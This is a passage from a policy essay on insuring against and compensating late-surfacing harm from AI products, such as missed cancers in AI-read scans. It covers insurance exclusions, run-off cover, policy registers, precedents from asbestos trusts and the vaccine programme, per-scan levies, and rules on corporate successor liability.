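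Early specialist policies may improve. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect them to follow the path of cyber insurance, which also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. However, Rosanes notes that standalone cyber policies were already available when ISO addressed cyber risk in its general liability forms, whereas no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer under state-approved terms) yet replaces the cover that the AI exclusions remove. Cyber insurance is also a limited guide to late-surfacing harm, because companies usually discover a cyberattack much sooner than patients discover a missed tumour.

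### Whether strict liability makes insurance too expensive

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks insurance is a reason to be cautious about strict liability. His view may be influential because he is leading the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and American courts often follow the institute's work.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if it makes products only slightly safer. He points out that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. When companies insure the same injuries, they pass the cost on in their prices, and the public pays twice. He is responding to the common argument that AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, so companies should pay for the harm regardless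 and spread the cost through liability insurance.

Suppose a product causes an average of €10 of injury per customer each year, and the customers' own insurance covers €7 of that. If the provider becomes liable for the full €10 and raises its price to match, customers pay for €17 of cover against a €10 loss. Legal and administrative costs add to the bill, as they did in the American asbestos litigation. Even if stricter liability prevented €2 of injury per customer, customers might well prefer the old rule.

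This argument is stronger for some kinds of loss than for others. It fits the homeowner's fire, since home insurance would probably pay for the house. It hardly applies to the pensioner, because few people can insure themselves against bad financial advice. The patient's health insurance pays for her treatment but not for the years of life she may lose. Some of the duplication also disappears if health insurers can recover their costs from the provider and reduce their premiums, although they still have to pay lawyers to recover the money.

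Abraham and Sharkey reply more generally that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They point out that ordinary policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that insurers can cover bodily injury without covering everything else. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, argues that growing litigation will create demand for specialised insurance against injuries from algorithms, though its scope and price remain uncertain. Even if both are right that insurers will eventually sell such policies, that doesn't answer Geistfeld's question of whether the public should pay for the same cover twice. His conclusion depends on how much safer strict liability would make AI, which nobody has measured. Until someone does, his argument supports concentrating compulsory insurance on losses that victims can't easily insure against on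 their own.

### What lawmakers could require

The simplest option is compulsory insurance. Britain has required most employers to insure against injury to their workers since 1972. The Product Liability Directive has no such rule. EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to have "sufficient financial coverage" for their liability, but it doesn't set an amount or require the cover to continue after the company closes. Compulsory insurance would have stopped the start-up from letting its policy lapse in 2030 while it was still trading. Insurers may make companies more careful, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how firms adopt safer practices to get lower premiums. But a law can't force insurers to offer affordable terms, and a policy with a broad AI exclusion could satisfy a badly drafted rule while covering nothing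 important. The law should therefore list the exclusions that insurers may not use against an injured person.

Compulsory insurance also has to outlast the company. English solicitors' firms must have six years of run-off cover when they close. If the same rule had applied to the start-up when it stopped buying insurance in 2030, the patient's 2033 claim would have been covered, but a claim in 2040 would not. To match the Directive's 25-year limit for latent injuries, the cover would have to last until 2052. The provider should pay for run-off gradually while it is trading, because a failing company can't afford a large final premium. Britain also lets victims claim directly from the insurer of an insolvent or dissolved company, up to the amount the policy covers. Without such a right, the company's other creditors might get the insurance money.

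Public reinsurance, in which the state insures the insurers, can limit the single enormous loss that insurers fear. Governments sometimes provide it where private companies won't. Britain has backed a reinsurance pool for terrorism since 1993. For the 1,000 clinics that use the same model, private insurers might pay the first €100 million and the state, in return for a yearly fee, the remaining €900 million. This could persuade insurers to drop their exclusions, but it could also leave taxpayers subsidising the riskiest providers. A government could limit the subsidy by charging more for models that many clinics share and covering only providers that keep proper records.

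A register of old policies costs far less than any of these. British employers had to have insurance, but the *ELCOP review 2009* found that only 56% of the 8,017 claimants who used the tracing service that year found an insurer. The rate was 48% even for policies issued after 1999. Insurers then set up the Employers' Liability Tracing Office, which MIB's *Helping claimants find a former employer’s insurer* describes as an independent, not-for-profit company funded by a levy. Insurers must publish a register of their policies or send the details to a tracing office. The FCA's *Tracing employers' liability insurers* requires a director's certificate and an auditor's report on the register every year.

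The tracing office's success rate was 77% in 2013, according to Insurance Post's *ELTO success rate hits 77%*. It rose to 87.4% in ELTO's *2024 Annual Report*, which put the database at over 40 million records, and to 91.4% a year later. Part of the rise may come from easier enquiries. ELTO's *2025 Annual Report* gives a success rate of 98.4% for accidents but 82.6% for diseases, where the relevant policy is often much older. The office also answered 99,938 enquiries successfully that year, many times the number of claimants in 2009, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

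A register of AI insurance could start while the policies are new. Each entry would name the provider, the product, the insurer, the policy number and dates, the type of policy and any retroactive date or AI exclusion. The patient's lawyer could then find the start-up's insurer, or learn that no policy applied, within minutes. A failed search is useful too, because Britain's fund for mesothelioma victims asks applicants for one, according to the DMPS annual review. A register can't create cover that nobody bought, but it is the best first step because insurers have the details now and may not have them in 2050. Prepaid run-off cover for high-risk systems should come next, with public reinsurance only if insurers refuse to sell that cover at a workable price.

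### A checklist for buyers

A provider or deployer can improve its insurance cover without waiting for new laws. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* recommends reading a company's policies together, because insurers may narrow cover through definitions and application forms as well as explicit exclusions. Jones Day's *A-Eye” on Coverage* suggests negotiating exceptions for incidental uses of AI and for bodily injury and property damage. For harm that may surface years later, a buyer should check the following points before signing or renewing.

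- Is the policy occurrence or claims-made? An occurrence policy is usually better for latent injuries, if an insurer will sell one.
- Does the retroactive date go back to the first use of the AI system, and will it stay there at every renewal?
- If the insurer adds an AI exclusion, does it apply only to systems used after that date? A claims-made buyer should insist on this, or buy a tail from the old policy.
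- Has the company reported every known fault that might lead to claims before the old policy ends?
- How does the policy define AI, and would a minor use of it, such as drafting one document, bring a claim within the exclusion?
- Would one model's repeated error count as one occurrence or thousands, and what would the insurer pay in each case?
- Do legal costs reduce the money left for victims?
- How long can the tail or run-off cover last, and does the contract fix its price in advance?
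- If one policy excludes a missed cancer, does another cover it? Large companies can sometimes fill the gap through a captive, an insurance company that they own, but a start-up rarely has the money.
- Does the hospital's contract require the provider to stay insured for a set number of years after the last scan, and to prove it every year?
- Who will keep a full copy of each policy, including its endorsements, for as long as the decision records?

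## Paying victims when the responsible company is gone or unknown

Better insurance terms come too late to help the patient in the original story, whose provider has dissolved and left no insurance. Article 8(5) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive says that member states "may" compensate victims like her through an existing compensation scheme for that sector or a new one, "preferably not funded by public revenue". This applies when victims get no compensation because nobody is liable under the Directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist.

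Governments are not required to set up a scheme. The article also covers only damage from defective products, so the pensioner's financial loss falls outside it. It is less clear whether the article covers a victim whose claim expired before she fell ill. On a literal reading she qualifies, because nobody is liable to her any longer, but paying her would partly undo the longstop deadline. A government should settle this when it writes its scheme's rules.

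Compensation for AI harm seems to be rare even when the company still exists. *What Comes After Harm* (2025) found it in only 65 recorded AI incidents, or about 6%, and AI companies paid in 53 of them. Some of the other incidents may have caused no loss that money could repair, so the figure doesn't show how many victims went unpaid.

A fund should pay only after any solvent company that owes the victim money has paid. If the start-up had been American, the patient could have sued its European importer or authorised representative. If it had built its software on another company's defective model, that company might have been liable as the maker of a component. The start-up was European and built its own model, so she has neither option. Where several companies are liable, Article 12 lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of them. Where the law limits each defendant to its own share,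 as in *Barker v Corus*, the victim bears any share that cannot be recovered. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, the victim gets only $20,000 of a $100,000 loss because the defendant that was 80% at fault has no money.

### Four schemes that already exist

| Scheme | Who pays in | Who qualifies | What the victim must show | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
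| American asbestos trusts | Bankrupt asbestos companies | People made ill by that company's products | Diagnosis and exposure | A percentage of a listed sum |
| US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | People injured by a covered vaccine | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering |
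| British Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme | Insurers that now sell employers' liability cover | Workers diagnosed since 25 July 2012 who can't find an employer or insurer to sue | Diagnosis, and exposure through an employer's negligence or breach of duty | A fixed sum that depends on age |
| Paris Convention on nuclear liability | The plant operator's insurer, then its government, then the member countries together | People harmed by a nuclear accident | That the accident caused the harm | The actual loss, as long as the money lasts |

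Section 524(g) of the American bankruptcy code lets a company hand its asbestos debts to a trust. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains the procedure. The company files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it, and transfers assets to the trust. A court order then sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust, and the company goes back into business without them. Claimants submit their medical and work histories, and the trust pays those who meet its written criteria without a trial. By 2011, 60 trusts had received about $37 billion in assets. By the end of 2010, they had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, an average of only about $5,300 per claim, although one person can claim from several trusts.

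### Why the asbestos trusts cut their payments

A trust has to divide a fixed sum between people who are ill now and people who will fall ill decades later. The Manville Trust took over the debts of a manufacturer with roughly 30% of the American asbestos market. *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (Lederer, 2005), Senate testimony by the trust's chief financial officer, describes how the trust's forecasts failed.

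The trust opened in 1988, six years after the manufacturer went bankrupt. Its founders expected at most 100,000 claims over its lifetime and planned to pay them all in full, but more than 100,000 arrived within a year. The trust froze nearly all payments from 1990 to 1995. It then paid 10% of each claim's value, and cut that to 5% in 2001. At that rate, it paid $17,500 for a mesothelioma claim listed at $350,000. By 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice, the trust had paid over $5 billion to more than a million claimants.

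Cutting payments early is fairer than waiting until money runs low. Suppose a fund holds €50 million for 500 expected victims, at €100,000 each, but 1,000 come forward. If it pays the first 400 in full, the other 600 share the remaining €10 million and get less than €17,000 each. If it pays 50% from the start, everyone gets €50,000.

Low payments are common across the trusts. An older figure in Pintas' *The Role of Asbestos Trusts*, from another law firm, puts the median payment at 25% of a claim's listed value. Claims Journal (2016) reports that the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby, counted 23 trusts that had reduced their payments. The institute blames abuse by claimants, and found that 69 of 100 sampled claimants had not listed every place they had worked. Some may have been hiding other exposures, but others may have forgotten a job from forty years earlier. A fund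 with an exposure register would not have to rely on claimants' memories.

Some claims are much easier to predict than others. The Manville Trust received 77% more cancer claims than its 1993 forecast and 163% more claims for other conditions. The 2001 forecast was closer, but it was too high by 8% for cancer and 22% for other conditions. Lederer explains that cancer depends on how much asbestos people inhaled, while social and legal factors strongly affect the number of claims for milder conditions. A fund for AI harm could probably predict claims for late-diagnosed cancers better than claims for distress caused by a chatbot.

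Government programmes have also underestimated claims. The advocacy group Public Citizen, citing GAO figures, reported that claims had exceeded initial predictions by 59% in a federal programme for people exposed to radiation and by 344% in one for nuclear-weapons workers. A fund for coal miners with black lung disease had borrowed $8.7 billion from the Treasury.

### Vaccines, mesothelioma and nuclear accidents

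Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Its central feature is a table of presumed injuries. For example, if a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Medical Brief's *Payout for vaccine injuries plan gets reboot from Kennedy* (2025) reports that the programme has paid $5.4 billion to 12,000 people, about $450,000 each. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites estimates that 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with roughly 50% in ordinary injury litigation.

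The programme's three-year time limit makes it a poor model for late-surfacing harm, because the limit runs from the first symptom even if the patient has no idea that a vaccine might be responsible. An AI fund that copied this rule would turn away many of the people it was meant for.

The British mesothelioma scheme is the closest match to the patient's situation, because it pays people who can't find anyone to sue. Its payments average more than £100,000. Today's insurers fund it whether or not they ever covered the employer, so the money doesn't run out when a particular company fails. But Parliament limited the scheme to mesothelioma diagnosed on or after its starting date, so people who were diagnosed earlier or who have a different asbestos disease get nothing from it.

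EU motor insurance law requires each member country to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Germany, insurers fund this body according to the number and types of vehicles they cover. If a hospital had lost the record of which company's software misread a scan, a similar body could compensate the patient using contributions from all providers of such software.

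The nuclear conventions allow for much longer delays. Tran explains that the Paris Convention makes the plant operator solely liable, even without proof of fault, and that protocols from 2004 extended the period for personal injury claims to 30 years. Property claims generally must be filed within ten. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the government another €500 million and the member countries together €300 million. No major accident has yet tested these arrangements. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which is not a member, has passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the €1.5 billion total.

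Making one company liable lets victims know whom to sue. But Tran notes that a nuclear operator is a large business, whereas the obvious company to hold liable for AI harm may be a start-up with little money. Germany and Austria also objected during drafting that the rule lets other negligent companies escape responsibility.

### Money set aside in advance

Mining and waste laws often require a company to provide money for the clean-up before it starts work. It can deposit cash, buy a bond from an insurer or get a bank guarantee. If the company closes the site properly, it gets the money back. If it disappears, the regulator uses the money to finish the clean-up.

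A bond works only if the regulator estimates the cost correctly. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which left regulators with guarantees from insolvent companies.

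When money is set aside decades in advance, a small error in the expected interest rate can leave a large shortfall. Suppose a landfill will need €10 million of work 30 years from now. At 3% interest, the owner has to deposit €4.1 million today. If the money earns only 1%, it grows to €5.6 million, just over half of what is needed. EU law requires landfill operators to charge enough to cover at least 30 years of care after closure, but some sites will need attention for longer.

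Bonds suit costs that are certain to arise, such as filling in a mine. For an AI provider, the cost that fits best is keeping records and old models after insolvency. By the earlier estimate, storing three copies of even a very large model for 25 years would cost about $36,000 plus the engineers' time, and a start-up could deposit that amount at launch. Compensation is much harder to cover with a bond. A bond large enough to pay for the missed cancers would keep most start-ups out of the market, and if the software turned out to be safe, the money would have sat idle for decades.

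### What a levy on each scan would cost

A levy spreads the cost by taking a small payment each time someone uses the system. In the screening example, 500 extra missed cancers per million scans, at €100,000 each, come to €50 million. If the fund pays the victims ten years after the scans and earns 3% a year in the meantime, it needs about €37 million at the start:

**levy per scan = extra missed cancers per scan × average award / (1 + interest rate)^years**

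**= 0.0005 × €100,000 / 1.03^10 = about €37**

The levy is proportional to both the excess rate and the award:

| Extra missed cancers per 1,000 scans | Award of €50,000 | Award of €100,000 | Award of €200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €4 | €7 | €15 |
| 0.5 | €19 | €37 | €74 |
| 1.5 | €56 | €112 | €223 |

Nobody will know the excess rate precisely. Given the margin of error calculated earlier, it could be from about 0.14 to 0.92 per 1,000 scans, which puts the right levy between €10 and €68. If awards rise by 3% a year, the increase cancels out the interest and the levy is €50. The levy must also cover running costs. It would be €44 if 85% of the money reached victims, as in the vaccine programme, and €74 if only half did, as in ordinary litigation.

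Suppose the provider charges the programme €3 for each AI reading. A levy of €37 would be more than twelve times the price, and the provider would probably say that it makes the product impossible to sell. But the loss exists even without the levy, and the 500 women would then bear it themselves. If the AI saves €20 of radiologists' time per scan, the programme seems to gain €17 per scan without the levy. With the levy, it loses €20 per scan and would do better to stop using that version, unless the software brings other benefits worth the difference, such as fewer false alarms.

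The levy would equal the €3 price at only 40 extra missed cancers per million scans. Researchers would need about 20 million women in each group to detect such a small difference, so regulators would have to set a low levy partly by judgement. If the levy depended on the best estimate of the net excess, no levy would be due on a system that did as well as the one in the MASAI trial.

### Proposals for AI compensation funds

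Several authors have proposed no-fault compensation for AI, which pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. They disagree mainly about who should finance it.

In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (October 2025), Sie proposed a compensation programme for injuries from medical AI, modelled on the American vaccine scheme. Sie argues that injury law exists to let victims hold wrongdoers to account, so a patient has no claim if nobody wronged her, however badly she is hurt. On this view, stricter liability stretches the law beyond its purpose, and a separate programme is the better way to help her. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* similarly recommends collective compensation through insurance or funds, and a system for investigating accidents. The investigations would matter a great deal for harm that surfaces late, because paying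 victims without finding out what went wrong won't prevent the next case.

In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) makes a narrower case for public money. In a regulatory sandbox, a government lets companies test new products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Tran argues that the government helps create the risk in a sandbox and should help pay for the harm, but leaves open whether the scheme would replace lawsuits or supplement them. In later work, Tran warns that state-backed funds for AI in general could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. That objection seems right for the screening start-up, which sold an ordinary commercial product, and it is consistent with the Directive, which favors private funding.

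Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers no-fault funds for harm from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The main practical obstacle is the lack of data for setting contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may also stay out to avoid subsidising the others. Haykel suggests starting with small pilots, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial agents. Such a pilot would produce data quickly because customers check their bank statements. It would provide little data on harms that take ten years to surface, so a medical fund would have to set its first levies using trials and cancer registries.

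### Keeping the incentive to be careful

Haykel also objects that developers may neglect safety if a common fund pays for their mistakes. A levy that rises as a company's own record worsens, as car insurance premiums do, would answer much of this objection. In the earlier example, the three companies read 50%, 30% and 20% of the million scans.

| Provider | Extra missed cancers per 1,000 scans | Total at a flat €37 | Levy based on its own record | Total on its own record |
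|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | €18.6 million | €7 | €3.7 million |
| B | 0.5 | €11.2 million | €37 | €11.2 million |
| C | 1.5 | €7.4 million | €112 | €22.3 million |

Under the flat levy, company A pays five times the cost of its errors, and company C pays a third of the cost of its own. The true error rates may take six years to emerge, and company C could be gone by then. The fund could charge every new system a cautious rate based on tests with old scans, then refund part of it as the cancer registry's results come in. That would tie up a start-up's cash, but it would also reward companies that test thoroughly before launch.

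The fund should also be able to recover money from wrongdoers. Haykel points to the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. European law would allow something similar, because Article 5 of the Directive lets a body that takes over a victim's rights bring the victim's claim. But the fund would have to act within the victim's time limit for suing, and it couldn't recover anything from a company that no longer exists.

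### Deciding which injuries count

A fund for AI harm needs a rule for deciding which injuries the AI caused, but nobody can determine this exactly for missed cancers. A table of presumed injuries, like the one for vaccines, avoids a separate dispute about each patient. The table's wording greatly affects the fund's cost. The figures below use the earlier assumption that 800 of the 2,500 missed tumours were plainly visible on the scan, and that the AI was responsible for 450 of those misses.

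| Who gets paid | Total | Levy per scan | Result for the 500 women whom the AI harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 women, €100,000 each | €250 million | €186 | All receive full compensation |
| The 800 with visible tumours, €100,000 each | €80 million | €60 | 450 receive full compensation and 50 receive nothing |
| All 2,500 women, €20,000 each | €50 million | €37 | Each receives a fifth of her loss |

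Under the rule in the last row, the fund pays each woman according to the probability of causation. The middle rule seems the best choice for a national programme that keeps its images, because it fully compensates nine in ten of the women the AI harmed for €23 more per scan. Under that rule, the fund also pays 350 women whose tumours radiologists would have missed anyway, and some of the other 1,700 will find the line arbitrary. The fund could let them prove their own cases, as the vaccine programme does for injuries not in its table.

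The rule shouldn't depend too heavily on what the software recorded. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers can design both a system's medical recommendations and the record that later determines who is liable. If a fund paid only when a log showed an AI error, its contributors would save money by keeping uninformative logs. Proof that the clinic used the system and that the tumour was visible should be enough for payment.

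A country can avoid having to decide which injuries count as AI harms by compensating medical injuries in general. New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme, in place since 1974, pays for treatment injuries out of levies and taxes and bars patients from suing for compensation. Under such a scheme, a patient doesn't have to find out whether software or a radiologist missed her tumour. But she may still have to show that someone should have seen it, and the AI provider pays nothing extra for a bad product unless the scheme charges it separately.

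### Keeping the industry from running the fund

Companies that finance a fund will want low awards, strict criteria and protection from lawsuits. The vaccine programme shows how much resentment such protection can cause. According to Medical Brief, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, called the programme "inefficient and corrupt" and complained that it merely shields manufacturers. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026) reports on a Senate bill to end the shield and on public health experts' warnings that this could severely reduce vaccine production.

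A shortage of vaccines can cause an epidemic, which gives the government a reason to protect manufacturers from lawsuits. It has no comparable reason to protect every company that sells screening software. An AI fund could leave the right to sue intact and deduct its payments from any damages the victim later wins. Sie would probably object that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from making useful products, but a developer whose levy already covers typical losses would have much less to fear.

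Victims' lawyers can also gain too much influence. GAO found that the asbestos trusts operate without government supervision and that each decides what information to release. The companies' lawyers wanted more disclosure to expose fraud, while victims' lawyers opposed it on privacy grounds. An AI fund could avoid part of this dispute if it published its criteria, forecasts and anonymous payment data every year, and if the levy were set by an actuary whom neither side appoints.

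### Claims left in an empty company

Victims can be left without a defendant even if the company never goes bankrupt, because a buyer that takes only selected assets can leave the old models and the liabilities behind. Under the usual American rule, a buyer of assets takes on the seller's liabilities only if it agreed to, the sale was a merger in disguise, the buyer is a continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud on creditors. A few states hold buyers liable in more cases. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the California Supreme Court held a company liable for a defective ladder made by its predecessor because it had bought the business and carried on the same product line. The Directive has no rule on successors, so the patient would depend on national law.

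The California approach suits AI well when the buyer keeps selling an updated version of the same system to the same hospitals. It would make buyers check how the old versions performed, and they would offer less for a company with a poor record. But if they feared unlimited claims, some might not buy at all, and the start-up would close with even less money for its victims. A law could limit the buyer's liability to the value of what it bought.

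A solvent company can also separate itself from its liabilities. In the "Texas two-step", it uses Texas law to divide in two and assigns the claims to one half, which then files for bankruptcy. Mealey's *Validity Of ‘Texas Two-Step’ Asbestos Bankruptcy Cases Presented To Supreme Court* (2026) describes how large, wealthy corporations have used this method for asbestos claims. The paper and building-products company Georgia-Pacific was the first to do this, moving its asbestos claims into a subsidiary, Bestwall, in 2017.

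More than eight years after Bestwall, a Georgia-Pacific unit, filed for bankruptcy, people with mesothelioma complained that it had shown "zero interest" in a plan to pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026). An appeals court had refused to dismiss the bankruptcy in August 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 1 June 2026. In February 2026 the same appeals court also voted two to one to keep litigation on hold in the bankruptcy of DBMP, a unit of the French company Saint-Gobain (Bloomberg Law, *Saint-Gobain Unit Defeats Asbestos Claimants’ Effort to Litigate*, 2026). Georgia-Pacific has promised to fund Bestwall's obligations, so the claimants may be paid in full, but mesothelioma typically kills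 within one or two years of diagnosis, and many of them cannot wait that long.

In 2023, however, a different appeals court threw out a similar bankruptcy by Johnson & Johnson over its talcum powder because the new subsidiary was not in financial distress. An AI company would also have a harder time copying the whole method, since section 524(g) applies only to asbestos, but it could still use bankruptcy to delay victims' claims. Under EU company law, when a company divides, the other parts can be liable if the part that took on a debt fails to pay. This protects existing creditors, so a woman with an undiscovered tumour would have to argue that she already was one.

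Lawmakers can make it harder to isolate the liabilities. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would impose strict liability on the developers of the most powerful AI models for harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. It defines developers to include affiliates that control the work, and each developer in the chain, back to the maker of the base model, would be liable to victims for the full amount. Victims would have six years from discovery to sue, with no longstop, but developers that release a model's weights would be liable only for harm within five years of the release. The bill would not help the screening patient, because it exempts models built for a single task. It also creates no fund for victims when all the liable developers have failed. But its rule on affiliates would be useful in any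 law on AI liability.

If providers paid a levy with each scan, splitting or dissolving the company would matter less, because the fund would already have that money. Lawmakers could also require providers to notify the fund, say, 90 days before they sell the business, split up or close. The fund could then collect unpaid levies and ask a court to block any transfer that would leave victims with nothing, while the archive collected the old models and records.
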